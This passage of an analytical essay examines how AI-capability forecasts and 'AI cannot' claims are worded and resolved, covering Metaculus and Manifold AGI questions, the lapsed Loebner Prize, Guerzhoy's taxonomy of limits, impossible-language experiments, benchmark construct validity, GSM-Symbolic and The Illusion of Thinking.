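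Anthony also required a single "unified" system, which should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees while playing the game. He explained that he wanted to rule out a bundle of four specialised programs presented as one, not to demand introspection. Because he gave that reason, a judge can apply the clause to cases he hadn't thought of. But many of today's systems are still hard to classify because they combine a language model with software that stores notes, runs code and feeds the results back. A judge could call that one system because the same model does the reasoning in every task, or could object that a different add-on does the work each time.

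Anthony allowed a yes by two routes, and added a third for disputes:

- someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria
- its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them
- if people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing take a majority vote

The second route is surprising because nobody has to run the tests. A company could settle the question with a paragraph in a press release if people found it credible. Companies gain from sounding impressive, so a sceptic would want to see the results. But a careful company would have to vouch for the number of SAT papers in its training data and for its system's performance on a game from the early years of home computers, and it's hard to see what it would gain by doing so.

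Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* now forbid the third route. Only administrators may settle a public question, and moderators should reject any that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes, unless it is important enough to deserve more time. Checking four tests and a training set would take far longer. Metaculus may well think this question important enough, but its administrators will have to work out for themselves how to settle it.

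### When a prize lapses

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for programs that tried to pass as human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online post from 2023, describes the 2018 final, which had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal, but none ever came close.

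According to the post, this is the hardest of the four tests because the judges look for the machine's weaknesses and can spend the rest of the round on any they find. The program must also hide what it can do, since a person who knows the exact population of Norway seems odd. Commercial chatbots have a further handicap because their makers train them to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment, but they had only five minutes each.

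The post also points out that a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If nobody could tell it from a person, each judge would be guessing and wrong half the time. The chance that at least two of the four judges are wrong would then be 11 in 16, or 69%. The program would miss the medal about three times in ten, but Anthony's criterion requires passing "reliably".

The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019, in a new format without judges. Two years later, a Metaculus user posted the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The five people who answered gave a median of July 2031 and put only a 0.5% chance on a date after 2100. They seem to have thought about when a machine would be good enough, and hardly at all about whether the prize would still be awarded. Metaculus eventually settled the question as Ambiguous.

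Anthony's question still works without the prize because he asked for a test "of the type" that would win it. Metaculus's policy is also to replace a defunct source with a working equivalent where possible. But nobody is responsible for running an equivalent test. A trader on Manifold sold out of a similar AGI market for this reason. The trader thought a yes would require someone to bother holding the test and a leading model that would pose as a person. Since companies discourage their models from doing that, the trader expected the market to resolve years after a model was able to pass.

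A related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed by December 2024 with a combined forecast of 60% from 791 people, and was waiting for an administrator to settle it. Another, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), asks about the gap between a machine passing that test and AGI. The median forecast from 41 people is 1.3 years, but nobody can start counting until someone decides that a machine has passed. A Metaculus checklist now warns against making one question depend on another.

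If nobody runs the required test, a question with a deadline resolves as no when the date passes. A question about when something will happen stays open, and Anthony's can stay open until 2200. Neither result is evidence that AI can't do the task. Sceptics often miss this when they point to a no, as do enthusiasts when they treat a date as a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

### A date that stayed two years away

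According to The Decoder, the median forecast for Anthony's question was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. The question was still open in January 2026, and by then the median had begun moving later again. The table compares this question with a more demanding Metaculus question on "general" AI, which requires, among other things, a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges.

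| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between the first two rows, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, passing early 2028 in February. The rows are also eight months apart, so the event stayed almost exactly two years away. Models improved throughout, which ought to have brought the date closer.

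One explanation is that forecasters were partly predicting whether anyone would run the tests or issue the statement needed to settle the question. Suppose models could already do everything required, and this was the only uncertainty. If the chance of it happening is the same every year, the expected wait doesn't get shorter as time passes. A median wait of two years implies a yearly chance of 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. Forecasters who thought this way would have moved their predicted date one day later for each day without news, which is roughly what happened.

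The stronger question supports this explanation. Its median moved four months earlier over the same period, so forecasters hadn't become more pessimistic about AI in general. Companies training models not to pose as people can't be the only cause, because both questions include a Turing test. The obvious candidates are the outdated parts of the weaker question, such as the lapsed prize, the limit on SAT papers and the Atari game.

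Some of the slippage is automatic, though. Many forecasters had thought the weaker question might be settled in early 2026. When those months passed and it was still unsettled, the median had to move later even if they had learned nothing else about AI. This affects a question with a median two years away more than one with a median in the 2030s, which explains part of the contrast between the two columns.

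The last row also shows both dates moving earlier, the weaker question's by more than nine months and the stronger question's by over two years. The lapsed prize was no easier to win, so forecasters must have been responding at least partly to the models, not just to the formal requirements for settling the questions. In the newest forecast, Metaculus still listed the weaker question as open, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a one-in-four chance of a date after 1 November 2029.

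The forecasters were probably mixing their views on the technology with their views on how the question would be administered, and a median doesn't show in what proportions. A wide range doesn't either, because someone who is sure about the technology and unsure about the administration gives the same wide range as someone with the opposite view. Anthony's rule on dates makes the two even harder to separate, because the date that counts is the first on which someone publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a panel ruled in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be 2026. A forecaster who expected this backdating had no reason to allow for administrative delay.

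People also worry that questions with detailed criteria will resolve yes too soon. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator would find it absurd to describe the system that satisfies the stronger question as AGI. The price implied a 76% chance of this, though the figure means little because only seven people had traded. The worry is still fair, because all the tasks are fairly short and a system could pass every one without being able to do a job that takes weeks.

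### Four other questions that went wrong

A Manifold user called RemNi created 25 markets on AGI, most of them for successive years up to 2048. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, attracted 341 traders. RemNi's description of AGI included the ability to plan, "learn quickly, and learn from experience", but didn't say how quickly or how anyone would check. This vagueness was tolerable while traders could ask RemNi to clarify. After RemNi deleted the account, a moderator proposed using another market's rules, which were based on a long, adversarial Turing test.

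Many traders objected. Some had bet on no because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test. One argued that leading companies try to stop their models deceiving people, so a test of deception would delay a yes by a year or two. Others preferred the standard of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a job done from home, but another trader replied that such a worker might not learn quickly. The moderator, who disclosed betting heavily on no, expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet and leaned towards the Turing test partly to avoid looking biased. The dispute was about the later markets, since nobody doubted that the answer for 2025 was no. Traders in those later markets had already staked play money on a definition that only RemNi could have explained.

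Markets on TIME magazine's Person of the Year for 2025 had a clear deadline and an undisputed source, but their wording still caused a dispute. TIME chose the "Architects of AI". People who had bet on "AI" thought they had won, but Kalshi and Polymarket both ruled that the people who make AI are not AI. 404 Media reported that bettors had spent more than $6 million on "AI" on Polymarket alone. The ruling is a natural reading of the word, and Polymarket warns users that a market's rules, not its title, decide the outcome. Still, the losers had correctly predicted the subject of the cover. They lost because they took "AI" to mean the topic, while the platforms took it to mean the technology itself. A market on whether "AI" will prove some theorem could fail in the same way if a mathematician and a model prove it together.

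A third failure may have come from a starting figure that was too low. In December 2024 a group called Sage ran a survey that included a question on AI companies' revenue a year later, measured as December's revenue times twelve. Sage gave the 2024 figure as about $4.5 billion. One forecaster predicted $17 billion, far below the $30.5 billion that Sage gave as the result. By Sage's figures, revenue had grown 6.8-fold in a year. The forecaster had heard from other sources that it was growing three- or fourfold, and a friend who looked into it thought the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which would make the growth 4.8-fold.

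The forecaster had arrived at $17 billion by multiplying Sage's starting figure by about 3.8, a guess at the growth rate. Multiplying $6.4 billion by the same guess gives roughly $24 billion. If the friend was right, a little over half of the error came from the survey's own background information, and the forecaster was only somewhat pessimistic about AI. This doesn't change who scored well, because the question was about the level of revenue, not its growth. But someone who used the result to show that even informed people badly underestimate AI would be relying on a starting figure nobody had settled, since the companies were private and didn't publish audited monthly accounts.

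In the last case, people disagree about what has already happened. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, would become feasible. In February 2023 a researcher reviewed the forecasts and judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, compared with the about 9 that the forecasts implied. He gave a range of 7 to 15 for the true number, which is wide for a count of past events.

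Other people who had been checking the same list disagreed with him on several tasks, and he changed two of his verdicts after they wrote to him. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, so the verdict depended on who counted as "the best human players". On transcribing speech, another grader had been about to say no because they remembered the standard as the best professionals, but they agreed that the answer was yes after rereading the survey, which said "a typical human". A third argument was about contamination, and whether a program counted as having learned to sort lists if its training data included sorting programs.

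These choices affected how good the experts looked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Then a reader found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could apparently write a high-school essay worth a high mark, a task that the scoring method treated as a 10% forecast. Counting it as a yes would raise its squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that adds 0.025 and brings the experts' score to about 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. The researcher left the task as a no because Bing's chatbot had come out just after his cut-off date.

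The main problem was the word "feasible", which AI Impacts had defined as something a leading laboratory could do within a year, whether or not it chose to. Nobody could observe that, so the researcher counted only what laboratories had publicly done. The experts had given AI a 90% chance of being able to beat people at the mobile game Angry Birds within six years. No machine had done so, and he marked the task as not achieved, although he thought the most likely reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried.

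## How to state which kind of limit is meant

"Cannot", like "feasible", can refer to different kinds of limit. Landgrebe and Smith argued against general AI on the grounds that a brain is difficult to emulate. Rapaport objected that they had shown only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Better mathematics could remove a practical limit but not a logical one.

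Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto distinguishes five kinds of limit in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He takes them from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that deals with what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. He applies them to human-level language, but they fit any task X.

| Kind of limit | What "AI cannot do X" means | What would refute it |
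|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program can do X, even with unlimited time and memory | A program that does X in every case |
| Intractability | A program could do X, but would take impossibly long | A method whose running time grows slowly as the cases get larger |
| Learnability | A fast program could do X, but no model can learn to from data people can collect | A model that learns X from such data |
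| Representation | This type of network cannot do X, whatever the strengths of its connections | Any set of strengths that does X, even one chosen by hand |
| Category error | X is not computation, so nothing a program does would count | No performance, only an argument about what X is |

Intractability depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the number of items. For 100 items, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

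Claims about computability and intractability cover every case of a problem, so a few successes don't refute them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Programs still get many cases right, and people can't solve every case either. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't show that machines will do worse than people.

Claims about representation depend on the exact type of system. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, can't add numbers of arbitrary length, because in a long enough sum some of the digits it needs come before those words. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks can't represent certain functions. The proof was correct but didn't cover networks with more layers, for which they had only a conjecture.

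Category claims include Searle's, which grants the machine a perfect performance.

### Penrose and Gödel

The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known claim about computability. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statement about numbers can't be proved from them. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so they can do something that no program can. He allowed that thinking might be a kind of computation that ordinary computers don't perform. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still counts the argument among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

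The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is true only if the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians can see that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, but a program using the same axioms can prove that too. To claim more, Penrose would need to know that mathematicians' own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown this.

Penrose never denied that computers can work within a fixed set of rules, as Lean does, so Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute him. But his argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any theorem that people prove from the standard axioms.

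### "Is" and "may be"

Guerzhoy separates definite claims about computability and intractability from conjectures that a problem may be uncomputable or intractable. A definite claim needs a proof, but people can support a conjecture with weaker evidence, such as a resemblance to a problem known to be hard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, pointed out that a thinker who learns something new must work out which of its other beliefs to change. Doing this perfectly is intractable in general, but Fodor didn't claim that people do it perfectly, so machines may not need to.

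A "may be" claim is also harder to refute, because only a success, or a proof that success is possible, would refute it. Someone who makes such a claim can give a probability, so that others can at least score it.

Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability. Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that language models lack a model of the world, and Judea Pearl that they can't reason about the effects of actions. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the open question in both cases is whether training can produce the missing ability. Part of the finding comes from Guerzhoy's own rule for reading arguments, which treats any claim that models lack a mechanism as a learnability claim by default. The finding is still useful because learnability depends on the data and the training method, and both change.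 In 2020 Bender and Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and that, they would argue, neither could any model trained only on text, but GPT-3 could do such sums the same year.

### A proof that human-like AI is unlearnable

One claim about learnability came with a proof. According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, nobody can feasibly train a machine to be human-like. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example in the data pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no larger than a given size, such that

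Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| ÷ |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains those that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like, and ε is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing, and Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof works by contradiction:

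1. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a certain puzzle is intractable. The solver sees strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the solver must say which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
3. Run it on the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
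4. Test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best one beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
5. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, which is impossible (given a standard assumption about hard problems), so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that companies are wrong to call human-level AI inevitable.

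*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap at step 3 of the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method had to learn human behaviour, but the strings in the puzzle have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on the strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof's appendix avoids this by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution", that is, on any pattern a computer can efficiently generate. But nobody needs an AI to learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some can't feasibly be learned.

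"Human-like" therefore changes meaning between the introduction to the proof and the proof itself. Guerzhoy shows this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same steps then "prove" that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. They would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

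A class of problems can be intractable even when particular members of it are easy. Settling open questions in mathematics may be inherently difficult, as *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues, but that doesn't mean the Riemann hypothesis is out of reach.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only patterns a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include strings no person would produce. A defender could also say that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, since people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they do so in practice. People may mostly use known algorithms, which a model could learn from published code, and their written working would show it the intermediate steps. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that even methods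 suited to its structure can't learn it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

In 2026 van Rooij repeated the conclusion in the Radboud University article *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The article doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the paper's low standard. This is hard to believe for written language, because language models predict the next word a person wrote far better than chance. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If every good result is taken to mean that the test was bad, no result can count against the theory. Their prediction that rigorous tests will expose large errors is better, provided someone specifies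 the tests beforehand.

Guerzhoy makes a broader argument against claims of intractability from the fact that people exist. If no physical process can feasibly produce beings that talk, then either P equals NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, which an AI company doesn't have.

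### Chomsky's impossible languages

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language has rules that no child would naturally acquire, such as forming a question by moving the third word to the front. English speakers turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "Will the dog in the corner bark?" by moving the sixth word, because the real rule depends on how words group into phrases. Chomsky thinks children learn quickly because an inborn universal grammar rules out impossible languages. If a machine learned both kinds equally well, he argued, we could learn nothing from it about how people acquire language.

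The word "equal" made the claim testable. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered English text in several ways and trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, from scratch on each version. They compared each model with one trained on ordinary English or a close variant of it.

| Change to English | Example or rule | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Hardest |
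| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for each sentence length | Next hardest |
| Local shuffle | Words move only within a small window | Easier, especially with small windows |
| Reversal | "bookshelf messy very his cleans He" | Close to the English variant |
| Counted ending | "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" | Almost the same as the English variant |

In the last row, a marker for the verb's ending comes four words after the verb. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each language and measured difficulty by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The models trained on English or its close variant had the lowest perplexity throughout.

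The differences for the counted ending were tiny, so the researchers also measured the model's surprisal at the marker, which is −log₂ p if the model gave the marker probability p. A marker with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. GPT-2 learned the counting rule, but it predicted the marker better right after the verb than four words later.

If Chomsky's claim covers every impossible language, it was therefore wrong about GPT-2 small. But Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that the model learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest had no word order to learn, and the next hardest had a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. Any learner would find those difficult, so the model's difficulty with them is little evidence about whether models share people's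 particular limits.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects to the counting test. It compared a marker four words away with one right next to the verb, so distance alone could explain the result. Tim Hunter proposes comparing two distant markers:

- four words after the verb: "He clean it with a big S red broom"
- after the verb's object: "He clean it S with a big red broom"

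If models share the human preference, they should find the second rule easier. This is a better test of Chomsky's idea, though it requires a grammatical analysis of every sentence.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to more languages and found that GPT-2 usually did better on the real ones, but the difference was sometimes not significant, especially late in training. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final error score was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text. This gap is far bigger than the one Kallini and colleagues saw, but it comes from a single training run on each kind of text.

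In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues still maintain that models learn impossible languages "just as well". The results for shuffled languages make that too strong as a general claim. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) defends a weaker claim that fits the mixed results better. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, so either side can still dispute which examples count. But because of the experiments, they now argue about particular rules and measurable gaps rather than about what models can't do "by design".

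### Rewriting a vague "cannot"

Someone who says AI cannot do X can find out which kind of limit they mean by answering these questions in order and stopping at the first no.

1. If a program did everything a person does when doing X, would that count as doing X? If not, the claim is about a category error, and no test of performance will settle it.
2. Could any program do X with unlimited time and memory? If not, X is uncomputable.
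3. Could one do it in a reasonable time? If not, X is intractable.
4. Could this type of network do it if somebody could choose the strength of every connection? If not, the limit is one of representation.
5. Could training produce such a network from data that people can collect? If not, the limit is one of learnability.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the speaker is claiming only that today's models don't do X. That is a respectable claim, but it gives no reason to expect the failure to last.

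The speaker should then say whether the limit is definite or only possible, which systems it covers, and until what date they expect it to hold. For example, "AI can't learn language the way a child does" might become "Before the end of 2028, no neural network trained from scratch on at most 100 million words will match typical eight-year-olds on a grammar test chosen in advance." This is a claim about learnability that depends on the word limit. A chatbot's good grammar doesn't count against it, since even GPT-3 learned from well over a thousand times as much text.

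## How to turn "real understanding" into a prediction

A claim that AI lacks "real understanding" is harder to rewrite than one about grammar, because the speaker may have no particular task in mind. Suppose a language model adds fractions correctly, and someone says it doesn't really understand them. Four steps turn this into a claim that a test could disprove.

1. *Say what the missing quality does for those who have it.* A child who understands fractions can see that 1/3 + 1/4 can't be 2/7, because 2/7 is less than 1/3.
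2. *Find a task where its absence should show.* Give the model 100 sums in which a smudge hides the second fraction, such as 1/3 + ▢ = 2/7, and ask whether any positive fraction could be under the smudge.
3. *Predict the size of the failure.* For example, the model will get at least 30 of the 100 wrong.
4. *Give people the same task.* If twelve-year-olds who are good at fractions also get 30 wrong, the model's errors don't show that it lacks something they have.

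Finding the task is the hard part. Without the smudge, a model could follow the rule for adding fractions, get 7/12 and reject 2/7 with no sense of how big either number is. The main check in *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) rejects a test if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it. Applied strictly, this check would rule out every test of behaviour, since Block's imagined machine with its stored conversations could pass any of them. A workable version considers only the shortcuts that a real model might take. Kalaitzidis says it would count against the method if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed this way.

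### Most benchmarks skip some of the steps

The same steps help give a test construct validity, which the bar exam lacked when GPT-4 took it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Their results can be compared with the four steps.

| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Say what the quality is | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
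| Justify the task | 53.4% offered evidence that the test measures the quality |
| Measure the size of a difference | 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty |
| Compare with people | 32.4% included a human baseline |

So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review.

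Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that its makers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning". They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with using its scores to measure logical reasoning, since a model also needs to read carefully and do arithmetic, and it may have seen the problems in training. When an ability has no agreed definition, they suggest at least saying what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

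### Defining an ability by its relations to others

One task is weak evidence about an ability as broad as "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should first write down how reasoning relates to other things they can measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a set of relations a nomological network in 1955. In the best-supported theory of human abilities, reasoning is made up of narrower tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. A reasoning test for models should show the same pattern, or researchers should say what different pattern they expect.

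Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that nobody has shown what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition, but not for an ability as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, and that each conclusion needs its own evidence. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little help in defining reasoning.

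The accounts conflict less than this suggests. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use Kane's approach themselves in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Anyone quoting a benchmark would do well to follow the same steps, which are to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Borsboom's objection to networks is also a strong one, because two quite different mechanisms could produce the same correlations. A sceptic making a claim about what happens inside the model should examine its internals, as Borsboom's account would require.

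When results don't fit the network, either the test or the theory may be at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if people always did that, no result could count against the theory. Freiesleben also points out that changing the network changes what the word means. A sceptic who removes a relation after it fails is therefore making a new claim about "reasoning", and should say so.

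In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked some of these relations using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped from the main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning tests than on a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they didn't. They also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score for both tests or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test.

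These benchmarks therefore give little support to the claim that models know a lot but can't reason, or to the claim that a high "reasoning" score proves reasoning. Knowledge and reasoning may still be distinct, because a general ability could be raising all the scores together, as many psychologists think happens in people, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect. Their method did separate tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, with a gain of 0.062. They also found, in one comparison, that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

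### School problems with new numbers

Three well-known studies have tried to detect a lack of understanding in models. The earliest, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is dated, but people still quote it. *GSM-Symbolic* took 100 problems from GSM8K and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A pupil who can work out the cost of ten notebooks can work out the cost of twelve, so a model that reasons should do about as well on the new versions. Other versions added extra steps or a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the 25 models tested.

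| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size is irrelevant, so the total is 190, but both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

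Changing only the names and numbers provides little support for that. GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's improved. For the smaller models, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) challenges the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each score on the 100 originals as exact, but Phi-3.5-mini's 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 94%. Its 82.1% on the new versions is just inside that range. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their method but accept that the falls are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions. Most of the models did worse on the new versions, which is suggestive, but they all took the same 100 originals, and those may have been slightly easier than average.

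The drops in accuracy after an irrelevant remark are much too large to be chance, but another possible explanation is that school problems rarely include pointless facts, so a model may reasonably treat the remark about small kiwis as relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a retest on leading models from 2026. Most of the drop disappeared once the writer removed the remarks that might affect the answer. This explanation works less well for the small models of 2024, two of which did no better when given eight solved examples where the correct solution ignored the remark.

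Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect so much variation from a pupil with genuine understanding, but they tested no pupils. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) tested both students and GPT-4, using a different set of problems from Mirzadeh's. The students solved 78% of the plainly worded problems and 64% of those with irrelevant information. GPT-4 solved 77% of the problems with irrelevant information, though its lead over the students could be due to chance. If irrelevant information lowers students' scores by 14 points, a similar fall in a model's score isn't evidence that the model lacks an understanding the students have. Falls of 50 or 60 points, as in the small models, would still need explaining.

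*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) repeated the test with changed names and numbers on three models, two of them fairly small. Scores fell by an average of 1.4 points when the models wrote out their reasoning and 4.3 points when they had to answer immediately. The prediction that new numbers would expose a lack of reasoning has done badly, except perhaps for models that must answer immediately.

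### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers at Apple, used four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers mainly tested models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

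Every model did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size got almost no answers right. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, they mostly began to fail at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Near the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Even when they were given a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same size.

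*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon replied that the study confused reasoning with "typing". Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging points were about two puzzles. Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, too many to list within the 64,000 tokens (word fragments) that the models could write. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these River Crossing puzzles and all Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks from their revised version.

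The criticism does not apply to the smaller puzzles. Even so, a small, constant error rate can make the score collapse on a long puzzle. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without an error only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08). Shojaee and colleagues respond that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. If the error rate were constant, that would imply a mistake on roughly 1.7% of moves, and a model would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than 60% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them. The error rate therefore seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, which is a more interesting weakness than a constant rate of small slips.

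It isn't clear how far people share this weakness, because nobody tested them under the same conditions, writing out every move in order with no disks to look at. River Crossing is better evidence because its solution is only 11 moves long. But Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have had little practice. That supports the claim that models depend on familiar material, which is narrower than a claim about reasoning in general.

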